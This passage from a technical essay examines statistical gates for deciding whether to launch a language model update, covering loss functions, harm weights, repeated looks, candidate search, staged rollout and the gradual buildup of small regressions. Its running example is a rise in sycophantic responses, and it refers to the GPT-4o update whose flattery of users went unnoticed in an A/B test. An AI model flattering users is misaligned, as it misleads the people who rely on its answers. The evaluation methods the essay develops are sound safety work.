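- Convex loss charges more for each successive point. One simple version is max(θ, 0)², which makes a 4-point regression four times as bad as a 2-point one.

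Averaging linear loss over the posterior gives a multiple of the posterior mean, so the width of the posterior has no effect. For excess loss, write m and u for the mean and standard deviation of a normal posterior, and z for (t − m)/u. Then

expected excess = u[φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))],

where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z and Φ has its earlier meaning. Under the flat prior, m is 1.00, u is 0.88 and the expected excess is 0.057 points. Under the informative prior it is 0.0035 points.

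The table adds a second candidate that the developer tested less thoroughly. Its posterior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.77 points.

| Quantity | Running example, flat prior | Running example, informative prior | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceedance probability | 12.8% | 1.5% | 13% |
| Mean regression (linear loss) | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Expected excess over 2 points | 0.057 | 0.0035 | 0.11 |
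| Expected squared worsening | 1.73 | 0.71 | 1.57 |

An exceedance gate can't distinguish the candidates in the first and last columns. The last has lower expected linear loss because it is no worse than the incumbent on average. But its expected excess loss is twice as high, because it is more likely to be far over the tolerance. Its expected squared loss is slightly lower. So the choice of loss can reverse the ranking of two updates even when everyone agrees about the data.

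Lindley's approximation for a fairly narrow posterior explains why:

expected loss ≈ L(m) + ½u²L″(m).

Here L(m) is the loss if the regression were known to equal its posterior mean, and L″ is the curvature of the loss at that point. Uncertainty adds nothing to the expected loss when the loss is linear, because the curvature is zero, but it adds a penalty that grows with the variance when the loss is convex. In the running example with the flat prior, the expected squared loss is 1.73, the same as for a regression known to be 1.3 points, although the mean is only 1.0. At a cliff, the curvature is effectively infinite and the approximation breaks down, which is why a significance test is so sensitive to noise near the tolerance.

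The prior also affects excess loss more than the exceedance probability. Switching from the flat prior to the informative one divides the probability by about 9 and the expected excess by 16. The expected excess falls further because the informative prior makes breaches of the tolerance both less likely and smaller, at 0.23 points on average instead of 0.44.

Linear loss seems the best default for sycophancy, since each flattering answer mostly harms the person who reads it, and the hundredth does about as much damage as the first. Convex loss makes more sense when harms compound, for example if users forgive occasional errors but abandon a product that makes them often. Excess loss is harder to justify, because it assumes that the first 2 points do no harm, even though they also expose users to more flattering answers.

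### Trading sycophancy against unsolved tasks

A tolerance says nothing about what the update is good for. Suppose the candidate also fails on fewer tasks, cutting the share of requests that go unsolved by 2 points. Take one unsolved task as the unit of harm, and let the harm weight h be the cost of one additional sycophantic response in that unit. Per 100 requests, launching then changes total harm by

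h × (posterior mean regression) − 2.

The developer should launch if this is negative. The break-even harm weight is 2/1.00 = 2.0 under the flat prior and 2/0.56 ≈ 3.6 under the informative one. Under either prior, the developer should launch the update if a sycophantic answer is about as bad as an unsolved task and block it if a sycophantic answer is five times as bad. The choice of prior matters only for weights between 2.0 and 3.6.

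This question is easier to answer than how much sycophancy matters overall, because reviewers only have to judge whether the weight they would give it is above or below the break-even weight. The 2-point gain is also an estimate, but under linear loss only its mean affects the decision.

Harm weights don't carry over from one loss function to another. If the developer penalized only the excess over 2 points, the break-even weights would be about 35 and 570. Those weights apply to a much smaller quantity, so they imply less tolerance of sycophancy than they seem to.

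The same calculation should set the tolerance for regressions. If an update gains g points and the harm weight is h, the largest regression worth accepting is g/h. A 2-point gain with a weight of 1 gives a tolerance of 2 points, and halving the gain halves the tolerance. A developer who applies the same tolerance to every launch is assuming that every update is equally useful.

With a flat prior and a tolerance set this way, linear loss reduces to the point-estimate rule. That rule looked too lenient in the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, but the regressions it wrongly accepted were only 0.2 points over the tolerance, and linear loss penalizes such small excesses very little.

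Health economists have argued for decades about whether to ignore statistical significance in this way. *The irrelevance of inference* (Claxton, 1999) argued that a health service should adopt whichever treatment has the higher mean net benefit, whether or not the difference is significant, and that uncertainty should affect only the decision about whether to gather more evidence. That decision matters for a launch gate too, and a developer who tests 50 responses and launches on the mean has skipped it.

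Goldberg and Johndrow (2017), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing*, applied linear loss to the experiments eBay ran in 2016, with revenue as the measure. For a normal prior, they proved that the best rule ships a change if its observed gain is above

−ms²/τ²,

where m and τ are the prior mean and standard deviation of the gains and s is the standard error. If past changes neither helped nor hurt on average, the cutoff is zero, equivalent to a one-sided p-value of 0.5. On eBay's data, which needed a prior with heavier tails, the average change was very slightly harmful. At the typical noise level, the best p-value threshold was 0.45 instead of the customary 0.05.

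This result shows how much an ordinary significance test can cost when benefit and harm are both measured in dollars. It doesn't transfer directly to language models, where benefit and harm have different units and may fall on different people. Goldberg and Johndrow also suspect that the 0.05 convention persists partly because it offers rough protection when teams keep retesting variants of a failed idea.

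### Exposure, severity and reversibility

A harm weight combines several judgments, and separating them makes each easier to discuss.

Exposure is the number of people an error reaches. If each of the 500 million people using ChatGPT weekly in April 2025 had sent one message a week, a 1-percentage-point increase in sycophancy would have added 5 million sycophantic responses a week. The benefits also grow with exposure. If every user gets both the extra sycophancy and the extra solved tasks, the number of users cancels out of the launch decision.

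The number of users affects how much to test. In Montazerhodjat and Lo's model, the best error rate no longer depends on the number of patients once there are more than about 200,000, but a drug that more people will take still warrants a larger trial. A developer with hundreds of millions of users should therefore run larger evaluations than one with few users, even if both use the same harm weights.

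Exposure also matters when the benefits and harms fall on different users. Suppose the task improvement applies only to coding, which makes up 30% of requests, and the added sycophancy only to personal advice, which makes up 10%. Per 100 requests, the update then solves 0.6 more tasks and adds 0.1 sycophantic responses, so the break-even weight under the flat prior rises from 2 to 6. This makes the update look better overall, but all of the added harm falls on people seeking advice, who get none of the benefit.

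Severity is the harm done by one instance. The health statistics that Montazerhodjat and Lo used include disability weights from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death. Mild anemia has a weight of 0.005 and terminal cancer without medication 0.519, about a hundred times as much. Nobody has an equivalent scale for chatbot behavior, and the same label can cover very different harms. Praising a mediocre poem and encouraging someone to stop taking medication are both sycophancy. A single weight for the category must average them, and the average can change if an update makes the worst cases more common. Scoring severe cases as a separate behavior would be safer.

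How easily a mistake can be reversed affects how long it lasts. Suppose each day of an unacceptable regression does 20 times as much harm as each day of withholding an acceptable update, and a wrongly blocked update reaches users 30 days late. If an unacceptable regression would go unnoticed for 90 days, H is 60 times B and the threshold is 1.6%. If the developer would restore the old model after five days, about as long as the GPT-4o episode lasted, H is 3.3 times B and the threshold rises to 23%. Under the flat prior, the developer would launch the update from the running example in the second case but not the first.

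Developers should be careful about claiming this discount. People noticed the GPT-4o problem quickly because the change was large. A regression of 2 or 3 points might go unnoticed until the next update replaced the model, so the 90-day figure is more realistic for the small regressions that this kind of gate is used to evaluate. Rolling back also can't undo the harm to someone who has already acted on bad advice.

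### Stucchio's expected-loss rule

Online experimenters already use a simple form of expected loss. Stucchio (2015), in *Bayesian A/B Testing at VWO*, described a rule for a commercial testing platform. He objected that the probability of choosing the worse version "treats all errors as equally bad". He defined the loss from choosing a version as how much better the other truly is, or zero if the chosen one is better. The experimenter sets a small amount ε, which some accounts call the threshold of caring, and collects data until the expected loss of one choice falls below it. In Stucchio's example, a team testing button colors hopes for a 10% gain and wouldn't mind losing 0.2%, so ε is 0.002.

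Applied to sycophancy alone, the rule would keep the incumbent in the running example. Under the flat prior, the expected loss is 1.06 points from launching and 0.057 points from keeping the incumbent. If the developer allows a tolerance by measuring losses from 2 points instead of zero, the two expected losses swap, because the estimate is halfway between zero and 2. With ε at 0.1 points, the rule would then launch this candidate, which a 5% exceedance gate blocks.

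The rule also gives some protection against accepting an update after too small a test. If 4 of 50 responses from each model were sycophantic, the observed regression would be zero, but the expected excess over 2 points would be about 1.3 points, so the developer would have to keep testing.

Hayden and Armitage (2025), in *Straightforward Bayesian A/B testing with Dirichlet posteriors*, report that the car-sales site Autotrader uses expected loss. Its business teams wanted to know what they could lose by putting the worse version into production. Autotrader sets strict thresholds for its most important metrics and major site changes, and looser ones for minor changes. Hayden and Armitage say that adjusting p-value thresholds would not have captured the severity of an error, and that people are reluctant to move away from 0.05.

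Stucchio's rule is weak because of what it leaves out. Schultzberg and Frånberg simulated product experiments with up to 1,000 users per group. As in their simulations of past records, 70% of the changes had no effect. The effects of the rest were normally distributed, with a standard deviation 0.20 times that of the outcome. They scored each rule by its regret, which was the size of the true effect whenever the rule chose wrongly, plus a fixed penalty for each launch to account for maintenance, complexity and lost opportunities. They compared Stucchio's rule with a standard frequentist method and two rules based on the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if the change has an effect divided by their probability if it has none. The looser of the two Bayes factor rules required a value above 2.

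When the launch cost was zero, Stucchio's rule had the lowest regret because it reached decisions fastest and launching a useless change carried no penalty. But it launched about half of all new versions, while the looser Bayes factor rule launched about 18%. The two rules had equal regret at a launch cost of about 0.003, only 2% of the average size of a real effect. Above that cost, the Bayes factor rule did better, and at higher costs the stricter methods did better still.

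The crossover comes so early because Stucchio's rule led by only about 0.001. Its launch rate was 0.32 higher, so a cost of 0.003 per launch was enough to cancel that lead. The simulation shows that minimizing the wrong loss gives bad decisions, but it is a poor argument against expected loss in general. The remedy is to add the launch cost to the loss function. If replacing a model counts as much as half an unsolved task per 100 requests, the break-even harm weights for sycophancy fall from 2.0 and 3.6 to 1.5 and 2.7.

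For a language model, the launch cost probably isn't close to zero. Customers may have to retest their prompts, and users lose habits they built around the old model. The new model may also have regressions in behaviors that nobody measured. Schultzberg and Frånberg doubt that launching is free for features that rely on language models, but their simulation covers ordinary product changes, so its 2% figure isn't an estimate for model launches.

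### Who should set the weights

Lindley insisted that the loss function should come from the people making the decision, and that the statistician's job is to help them express it. For generic drugs, he considered both the manufacturer, who worries that a satisfactory drug will be rejected, and the regulator, who worries that a bad one will be approved. With AI updates, the developer usually plays both roles.

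A developer's incentives may distort the weights it assigns to harms. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece published by the free-market group FEE, argues that the FDA is too cautious because the victims of a bad drug can be identified and written about, while nobody can name the people who died waiting for a good one. A developer faces some of the same pressure, especially after a public failure. But unlike the FDA, it also earns money from launching, and most of the harm from a small regression falls on users who will never trace it to an update. For small regressions, weights that are too low therefore seem a greater danger than weights that are too high.

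Montazerhodjat and Lo propose a board of patient representatives, perhaps joined by doctors, companies and regulators, to estimate the costs of each kind of error. The board would only advise, so that no group could manipulate approvals through its estimates. An AI developer could set up a similar board of users, clinicians and outside researchers. Its members would probably disagree, so the developer would have to decide how to combine their estimates. Suppose three reviewers give sycophancy harm weights of 1, 1.5 and 9.5. If the developer uses the average, 4, it would reject the update in the running example under either prior. If it uses the median, 1.5, it would launch the update under either. Averaging gives one very worried reviewer something close to a veto, while the median stays the same however high that reviewer's weight is.

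Different users may also deserve different weights. An article in UCLA Anderson Review defends letting the FDA accept more risk for patients who have run out of treatments, though it notes that such discretion could be unfair and is hard to explain. A developer could similarly offer an update to programmers who ask for it and keep the current version as the default for everyone else.

Like the tolerance, the weights need to be fixed before anyone sees the results. The FDA's 2026 draft guidance on drug and biologic trials already lets companies base success criteria on benefit and risk or on decision theory if they specify the criteria in advance, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*.

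### Harms that convenience can't offset

A deeper objection is that some harms should never be traded for convenience, whatever the weight. Suppose a developer decides that one dangerous medical answer is as bad as 10,000 unsolved tasks. Over 100 million requests, an update that cuts the share of unsolved tasks by 2 percentage points solves 2 million more. Under that weighting, the update could produce as many as 200 more dangerous answers and still be worth launching. Many people would find that repugnant, and raising the weight to a million would still allow two. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge the same difficulty with drugs, where regulators may have to weigh small benefits for many patients against devastating consequences for a few.

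The usual reply is that refusing to trade grave harms against benefits is impossible in practice. Every update has some chance of increasing every grave harm, so an infinite harm weight would block every update, including those that probably make the model safer. Keeping the incumbent can also cause harm, because it gives some dangerous answers. Societies make such trades constantly, for example when they set speed limits.

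This reply rules out an infinite weight, but not a hard limit on probability. A developer could require that the probability of a regression above 0.2 points in dangerous medical advice stay below 1%, whatever the update's benefits. In the earlier example, the incumbent gave such advice in 2 of 2,000 responses and the candidate in 10. With flat priors, the probability of a regression above 0.2 points is about 86%, so the update fails.

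Limits like this need a lot of data. Suppose both models give dangerous advice in 0.1% of responses. With 3,000 responses from each model, three of them dangerous, the probability is still 2%, and the candidate fails. The probability falls to 0.85%, and the candidate passes, when each model gives four dangerous answers in 4,000 responses. Even with 4,000 responses, chance alone would often block an unchanged model.

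Hard limits and harm-weighted totals can be combined. The gate first checks a short list of grave behaviors against hard limits, without pooling data across behaviors. If the candidate passes, the gate adds up the harm-weighted regressions and benefits for everything else and approves the launch if the total is favorable. A 1% limit still implies a loss ratio, since it treats a false pass as 99 times as bad as a false block. But the limit prevents a large gain in convenience from justifying extra risk, which a single weighted total always allows.

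Hard limits work badly when an update reduces one grave harm but increases another. A candidate that gives far fewer dangerous instructions but recognizes slightly fewer medical emergencies could fail such a limit, although it would probably save lives overall. Reviewers could instead compare grave harms by expected loss, and count convenience only if that comparison doesn't rule the update out. Critics of trading lives for convenience could accept this rule, but reviewers would still have to decide how many dangerous instructions are as bad as one missed emergency.

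## Repeated looks, many candidates and the decision to stop testing

The gates described so far are applied to one candidate once, after a set number of responses. In practice, teams watch the results arrive, try several candidates and can usually pay for more tests. Watching the results and choosing among candidates both weaken the protection of a 5% threshold. Teams that can pay for more tests can also keep testing instead of launching or blocking an update.

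### Why the posterior survives early stopping

Suppose the developer in the running example computes the exceedance probability after every 400 responses from each model and launches the first time it falls below 5%. The posterior is still correct then. The decision to stop depended only on data already in the calculation, so it multiplies the likelihood of every possible true regression by the same factor, which cancels out when the developer rescales the posterior to total 1.

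If the prior matches the real distribution of regressions, fewer than 5% of launched candidates exceed the tolerance, however often the developer looked at the data. This is because every launched candidate had a probability below 5% of exceeding the tolerance when it launched, and those probabilities are calibrated when the prior is right.

Repeated looks raise the non-inferiority test's error rate above 5% for a candidate whose true regression is exactly at the 2-point tolerance. The observed regression drifts above and below 2 points as data arrive, and each look is another chance for it to be low enough to pass. A flat-prior gate launches this candidate 5% of the time with one look and about 13% of the time with five equally spaced looks. With unlimited looks, the gate would be certain to launch it eventually.

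These two results don't conflict, because the first is about launched candidates and the second is about candidates at the tolerance. But the first depends on the prior being right. A developer with five past updates can't be confident of that, so it has good reason to care about the error rate too.

### A simulation of continuous monitoring

Schultzberg and Frånberg measured how much monitoring inflates the errors of several rules in A/B tests. They simulated 10,000 experiments with up to 5,000 observations per group and applied each rule after every 50. They counted a false positive when a rule declared the new version better although the two were identical. In a second scenario, the new version was better by 0.2 standard deviations.

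| Stop and declare the new version better when | False positives | Average observations per group to detect the real effect |
|---|---|---|
| A one-sided 5% test is significant | 30.3% | 185 |
| Its probability of being better passes 95% (flat prior) | 30.3% | 185 |
| It is ahead and the expected loss is below 0.02 | 49.9% | 85 |
| It is ahead and the Bayes factor passes 20 | 1.6–1.9% | 502–525 |

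The first two rows match because the two rules are algebraically the same, so a team that replaces p-values with flat-prior probabilities and keeps checking gains no protection.

The expected-loss rule picks whichever version is ahead once the data are precise enough, so when the two versions are identical, it picks the new one half the time. The earlier simulation of launch costs showed that this is harmless only if launching is free.

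### Ville's inequality

The Bayes factor rule does so well because of a result that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. The Bayes factor here averages over a prior for the size of the effect. For any error rate α,

P(Bayes factor ever reaches 1/α | no effect) ≤ α.

The proof resembles an argument about gambling. When there is no effect, the Bayes factor behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, plays only fair games, can't go into debt and plans to quit on reaching $20. Because the games are fair, the gambler's average holding stays at $1, so the chance of reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds even if the gambler checks the balance after every game.

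The bound holds for any prior that is a probability distribution, which excludes a flat prior over all regression sizes because it doesn't have a finite total. When Schultzberg and Frånberg made the prior half or twice as wide as the real effect, false positives stayed below 2%, and detecting the effect took at most 12% longer. A wrong prior still made the posterior probabilities unreliable, so a developer who uses the Bayes factor to limit false positives can still get a poor estimate from the posterior.

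### Comparison with planned looks

Researchers usually monitor clinical trials with a group-sequential test. They fix the maximum sample size in advance and use a stricter cutoff at each look than a single test would need, which keeps the chance of a false positive across all looks at 5%. The common O'Brien–Fleming version is very strict early on and close to an ordinary test at the end. Schultzberg and Frånberg compared it with Bayes factor stopping in experiments of up to 1,000 observations per group.

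| Method | False positives | Real effects detected | Average observations per group | Squared error of estimate (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-sequential, 14 looks | 5.1% | 99.6% | 430 | 5.9 |
| Bayes factor, normal prior | 1.1% | 94.1% | 405 | 3.0 |
| Bayes factor, true distribution of effects known | 0.3% | 89.9% | 478 | 2.7 |
| Bayes factor, prior from mixed programs | 0.7% | 91.0% | 432 | 10.4 |

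The group-sequential test missed far fewer real effects than the Bayes factor rules, but the comparison isn't quite even. Part of the difference arises because the group-sequential test used the whole 5% error allowance, while the Bayes factor rules used about 1% or less. The Bayes factor cutoff also rises slowly as data accumulate, which makes borderline effects harder to detect late in an experiment.

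The Bayesian estimates were closer to the truth when the prior was good. Experiments that stop early tend to stop on a lucky run, which exaggerates the estimate, and shrinkage corrects some of this. The gain comes from the shrinkage, not the stopping rule, so a frequentist could get a similar benefit by shrinking the estimate after a group-sequential test. The error was larger with a prior from a poorly matched record than with no shrinkage.

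Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, found the same order in simulations for Adobe. The group-sequential test had the most power, and a Bayes factor with an uninformative prior had the least. Adobe instead chose confidence sequences, intervals that stay valid at every look. Confidence sequences needed two to three times as much data as a test with a single look. In 2,089 real experiments, repeated use of an ordinary test gave 308 significant results that the confidence sequences did not confirm. Some of those 308 effects may have been real, since the true effects are unknown.

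### Moving the comparison to the tolerance

These simulations all test for any improvement, while a launch gate tests whether the regression is within the tolerance. For normal data, the results carry over if the effect is defined as t − θ, the amount by which the candidate's regression falls below the tolerance. "No effect" then means a regression of exactly t. The error rate under equally spaced looks depends on the number of looks, not the sample size. A developer who checked a flat-prior gate after every 20 responses, up to 2,000 from each model, would therefore launch a candidate at the tolerance about 30% of the time, and worse candidates less often.

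Ville's inequality also applies here, but the prior must be chosen more carefully. In a product test, many changes have no effect, but here nobody expects a regression of exactly 2 points. The Bayes factor therefore doesn't compare two believable hypotheses and only limits the error rate. Its prior should cover regressions below 2 points, with most of the weight near zero.

In the running example, with the earlier prior (mean zero, standard deviation 1 point) cut off at 2 points, the Bayes factor is 0.96, far below the 20 required to launch. The data are about as probable under a regression of exactly 2 points as under the cut-off prior. But without the cutoff, the same prior gives an exceedance probability of only 1.5%. The two results are compatible because this probability was already 2.3% before the test, and the data barely changed it.

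If the observed rates held steady, the Bayes factor would reach 20 after about 14,000 responses from each model. The candidate would pass a one-look non-inferiority test after 4,200 responses from each model and a five-look O'Brien–Fleming test after about 4,800. The gap is smaller for a better candidate. If the observed regression were zero, the Bayes factor would reach 20 after about 2,600 responses, and the candidate would pass the one-look test after about 1,000.

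A developer that runs its own evaluations can decide in advance when to look, so planned looks usually seem the better choice. The developer can still base its decision on the posterior. With five equally spaced looks, lowering q to about 1.7% at every look keeps a flat-prior gate's error rate near 5%. Bayes factors make more sense when nobody can plan the looks, for example when many teams watch the same live dashboard.

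### What an expected-loss limit promises

Stucchio's rule stops testing once the expected loss falls below a limit ε. If the prior is accurate, the average true loss across all such decisions stays below ε, however often the developer looked at the results. As with exceedance probabilities, this is because an accurate prior makes each posterior expected loss equal to the average true loss among updates with that result.

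The guarantee fails if the prior is wrong. Suppose the developer counts only regression beyond 2 points as a loss, sets ε, the limit on expected loss, at 0.1 points and uses a prior standard deviation of 1 point. After 2,000 responses from each model, an observed regression of 2.77 points just meets the limit. If regressions actually vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, updates with that result have an average loss of 0.68 points, nearly seven times what the developer expected.

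### Choosing among many candidates

Testing many candidates raises the chance of accepting a harmful one, much as repeated looks at the data do. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search over 100 candidates, each slightly over the 2-point tolerance at 2.05 points and tested with 2,048 paired comparisons. When any candidate that passed a 5% non-inferiority test could launch, a harmful one launched in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates cut this to 3.0%.

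They also tested two alternatives that avoid such a strict cutoff. The developer can use separate development data to choose one candidate and test only that one, or test candidates in an order fixed in advance and stop at the first failure. Both kept false passes below 5%. The simulated candidates were independent, whereas checkpoints from one training run have much in common, so a real search would probably inflate errors less. The excess harm was also only 0.05 points, but the uncorrected procedure doesn't cap it at that level.

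A team that fails the gate, adjusts the model and tries again on the same prompts is also searching. Zhang and colleagues treat each retry as a new attempt that needs new data. To limit the overall risk, a developer can divide the error rate among the attempts, for example by allowing 1% for each of five attempts.

Bayesian estimates need no correction for selection if the prior is right. Suppose a developer tests 20 candidates whose true regressions average zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, using the running example's sample size. The candidate with the best result will show an improvement of about 2.5 points on average, but its true improvement will average 1.4 points. Shrinking the observed improvement using a prior that matches the distribution of true regressions also gives 1.4 points.

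The correction fails if the prior describes a different population. If the 20 candidates are near-copies with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best has a true improvement of about 0.1 points, but using the same prior gives an estimate of 0.95. The problem is worse when the candidates come from a bad training run. If ten candidates each have a true regression of 2.05 points, the gate with that prior passes each about 31% of the time and, if the results are independent, passes at least one 98% of the time. A hierarchical model could help by estimating the batch average, which would show that the whole batch was close to the tolerance.

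If engineers adjust a model until it does well on particular prompts, its behavior on those prompts no longer represents its behavior with users. No prior can correct for this, so the developer needs new prompts to evaluate the model.

### The BRIDGE gate

*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) describes a way to reuse existing data, since holding back new data is expensive. The gate splits the labeled examples into three parts. It picks the best candidate on two of them and scores it on the third, then repeats this until each part has been used once for scoring. It resamples the combined results 20,000 times and accepts an update only if the 5th percentile of the gain is above half a point. After accepting, it repeats the selection on all three parts to choose the final candidate.

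Sunaryono tested each accepted update on further data that no rule had used, and counted it as a "false improvement" if it did no better there than the old model. Across five collections of tasks, accepting any apparent gain produced 12.5% to 25.6% false improvements, while BRIDGE produced at most 1.7%. The following comparison of BRIDGE with other rules uses 11 datasets that played no part in BRIDGE's design. An update is worthwhile if it gained more than half a point on the further data.

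| Rule | False improvements among accepted updates | Worthwhile updates accepted per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any apparent gain | 19.1% | 59.5 |
| Corrected t-test, choosing again in each split | 2.3% | 29.8 |
| Choose on two-thirds, judge on one-third | 1.3% | 13.4 |
| BRIDGE | 1.1% | 24.9 |

All three stricter rules use separate data to select a candidate and to evaluate it, and they remove most of the errors. This separation seems to matter more than the details of BRIDGE, whose advantage over the corrected t-test was not statistically significant on these datasets. BRIDGE accepted nearly twice as many worthwhile updates as the simple split, but it still rejected more than half of those available.

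The BRIDGE experiments used small models for tabular data, and the updates were mostly new decision thresholds and combinations of models. BRIDGE requires an improvement, so a gate that allows small regressions would need a different margin. Nobody has shown that the method works for language model launches, though it needs only scored responses and would take little effort to try.

### When another test is worth its cost

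A developer with an uncertain result should compare what a further test could save with what it costs. It should continue if

expected loss of deciding now − expected loss of deciding after the test > cost of the test + cost of the delay.

Schultzberg and Frånberg derive the best policy for a sequence of such choices by working backward from a deadline. In one numerical example with ten testing periods, the evidence needed for a launch stayed roughly constant for six periods, then fell as the deadline approached and waiting became less valuable.

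In the running example, the candidate leaves 2 fewer tasks unsolved per 100 requests. Suppose one extra sycophantic response is as bad as 1.5 unsolved tasks. Under the flat prior, the posterior mean increase in sycophantic responses is 1.00 point, so launching now saves the equivalent of 2 − 1.5 × 1.00 = 0.5 unsolved tasks per 100 requests. One more test has value only if it could raise the posterior mean above 2/1.5 = 1.33 points, which would reverse the decision to launch.

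Write m and u for the current posterior mean and standard deviation, s for the standard error of the new test, h for the harm weight and b for the break-even regression. The posterior mean will move by a typical amount r = u²/√(u² + s²). With k = (b − m)/r, the expected saving is

hr[φ(k) − k(1 − Φ(k))].

Collecting another 2,000 responses from each model would prevent about 0.18 unsolved tasks per 100 requests. Even a perfect test would prevent only 0.31. If another update will replace this one in 60 days, the extra test justifies a delay of up to about 15 days, ignoring its price. Chat responses take far less time than that to collect, so the developer should keep testing.

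The price of testing matters more for agents. At Bhardwaj's prices for complex runs, the test would cost $20,000 to $60,000. For a developer with a million requests a day, it would prevent about 105,000 unsolved tasks over 60 days, at 19 to 57 cents each. A developer with a thousandth of that traffic would pay $190 to $570 to prevent each one, and should probably decide with the data it has.

With a prior standard deviation of 1 point, the expected saving falls from 0.18 to 0.006, which justifies only about seven hours of delay for the test. A developer who trusts a narrow prior too much will therefore also stop testing too soon. Considering only one batch size can also mislead, since a small batch may be unable to change the decision when a larger one could.

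### Stopping when the estimate is precise

The UK AI Security Institute has published optstop, a simpler tool for language model evaluations. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes its rule, which ends testing once the 97% posterior interval for a model's score has narrowed to a set width, 5 points by default. Optstop applies the rule both to repeated runs of one prompt and to whole tasks.

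Pilditch tested the stopping rule in nine settings with about 2,000 planned trials each, covering three kinds of score and three levels of performance. The rule would have removed 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. For pass-or-fail scores, which are the most similar to behavior rates, it would have removed 59% to 84% of the trials.

Stopping once the interval is narrow enough mostly avoids the peeking problem, because the decision to stop doesn't depend on getting a favorable result. But an interval narrow enough for a general report is too wide for a launch decision. In the running example, a 5-point target would end testing after roughly 550 to 620 responses per model. At that point the standard error of the regression would be about 1.6 points, so if the observed regression were 1 point, there would be a 27% chance that the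 true regression exceeded the tolerance. For a launch decision, the target width should apply to the regression itself and be much smaller.

Rare events cause another problem, since a run with almost no events looks precise very early. When the estimated rate falls below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. In a test on synthetic data with a true rate of 0.65%, the version without this adjustment stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, while the version with it continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%.

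That test applied the extra caution to any rate below 10%, though, and the default threshold is 1%. An early estimate of 2.7% might not trigger extra testing under the default. The rule also adds testing only when scores are low, so a developer must record the unwanted behavior as the event. If the developer records safe responses instead, a model that is safe 99% of the time gets no extra testing. And a behavior that occurs in 0.1% of responses would still not appear in 910 trials about 40% of the time.

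### Staged rollout

A developer can also release the candidate to a small share of users, measure its behavior, and expand or withdraw it. This limits the damage from a false pass and gives the developer evidence from real conversations, which a fixed set of prompts can't provide.

The earlier example on reversibility shows how useful a rollout might be. In that example, the harm ratio was 20 to 1, a bad update went unnoticed for 90 days, and wrongly blocking an update caused a 30-day delay. Suppose the developer now gives the candidate to 5% of users for a week before deciding. The table shows the expected loss from each action, measured in days without an acceptable update, assuming that the rollout never rejects a good candidate.

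| Action | Flat prior (12.8%) | Informative prior (1.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to everyone | 230 | 27 |
| Block | 26 | 30 |
| Staged rollout that catches every bad update | 7 | 7 |
| Staged rollout that catches half of them | 113 | 19 |

A reliable rollout is by far the best action under either prior, but under the flat prior it beats blocking only if it catches at least about 91% of bad updates. These costs are invented, and the arithmetic does not replace evidence from real launches.

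A staged rollout usually has enough users, since 5% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 would have been 25 million people. But the developer also has to measure the right behaviors. OpenAI's small A/B test that month was in effect a first stage, and it missed the update's sycophancy. A useful rollout would score a sample of responses for each behavior of concern.

The developer will also look at a rollout's results repeatedly. It can withdraw the candidate at the first serious warning, because a false alarm only causes some delay. Expanding to everyone is the step that can produce a false pass, so that decision needs planned looks or a Bayes factor. Even the first stage can expose real people to grave harms, so the developer should apply its hard limits on those harms before the rollout begins.

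## How small accepted regressions add up over many updates

All the gates so far compare the candidate with the incumbent. A candidate that launches becomes the next incumbent, so no later comparison includes its regression. Each decision can therefore be defensible while a behavior gets steadily worse.

### Ten launches that each pass

Suppose ten updates in a row each truly raise sycophancy by 0.5 points, and each evaluation measures exactly that. The tolerance is still 2 points and the standard error is still 0.88. The non-inferiority test passes every update because the upper bound is 0.5 + 1.45 = 1.95 points. The Bayesian gate with the one-point prior also passes every update, with an exceedance probability of 0.5%. After ten launches, the share of sycophantic responses has risen from 8% to 13%. At the pace of GPT-4o's major updates, ten updates would take about two years.

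The example assumes that the standard error stays at 0.88 and that every update passes. In practice, the standard error would rise as sycophancy became more common, so by the tenth update the developer would need about 2,900 responses from each model to keep it at 0.88. With realistic noise, some updates would also fail by chance. The non-inferiority test would pass each update about 52% of the time, and the gate with the one-point prior would pass each about 90% of the time, so the informative prior speeds up the decline.

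Larger evaluations don't solve the problem. With perfect measurement, both gates would pass ten regressions of 1.9 points each, or 19 points in total.

The developer could instead split the 2-point tolerance into 0.2 points for each of the ten updates. But then a candidate with an observed regression of zero would need about 100,000 responses from each model to pass the non-inferiority test, compared with about 1,000 at a 2-point tolerance.

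### Why a prior centered on zero hides the drift

The one-point prior shrinks each observed regression from 0.5 to 0.28 points, so the ten estimates add up to 2.8 points instead of 5. Because the prior mean stays at zero, the gate discounts the tenth small regression in a row as much as the first, treating each as probably half noise.

A developer can instead estimate the prior mean from the series, much as a hierarchical model estimates a group mean across behaviors. Write μ for the average true regression per update. With a flat prior on μ, and with τ and s as before, the posterior after k updates is

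μ ~ Normal(average observed regression, (τ² + s²)/k).

After ten updates, its mean is 0.5 points and its standard deviation is 0.42, so the probability that updates tend to increase sycophancy is 88%. The estimates for the individual updates rise back to 0.5 points, and their total to 5. The probability of drift would reach 95% after about 20 such updates.

Learning the mean reveals the drift but doesn't stop it. If the eleventh update also shows a regression of 0.5 points, the probability that it is more than 2 points worse than the incumbent is still only about 1.4%, so it launches. That probability is correct for the single update, but to stop the decline, the gate has to test the total regression across updates.

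### Bio-creep in medicine

Medical statisticians call the buildup of small accepted losses biocreep. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparison for the next generation of trials. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, regulators typically want a new drug to preserve at least half of the established drug's effect. If each new drug kept only half of its predecessor's effect, the third replacement would have one-eighth of the original drug's effect.

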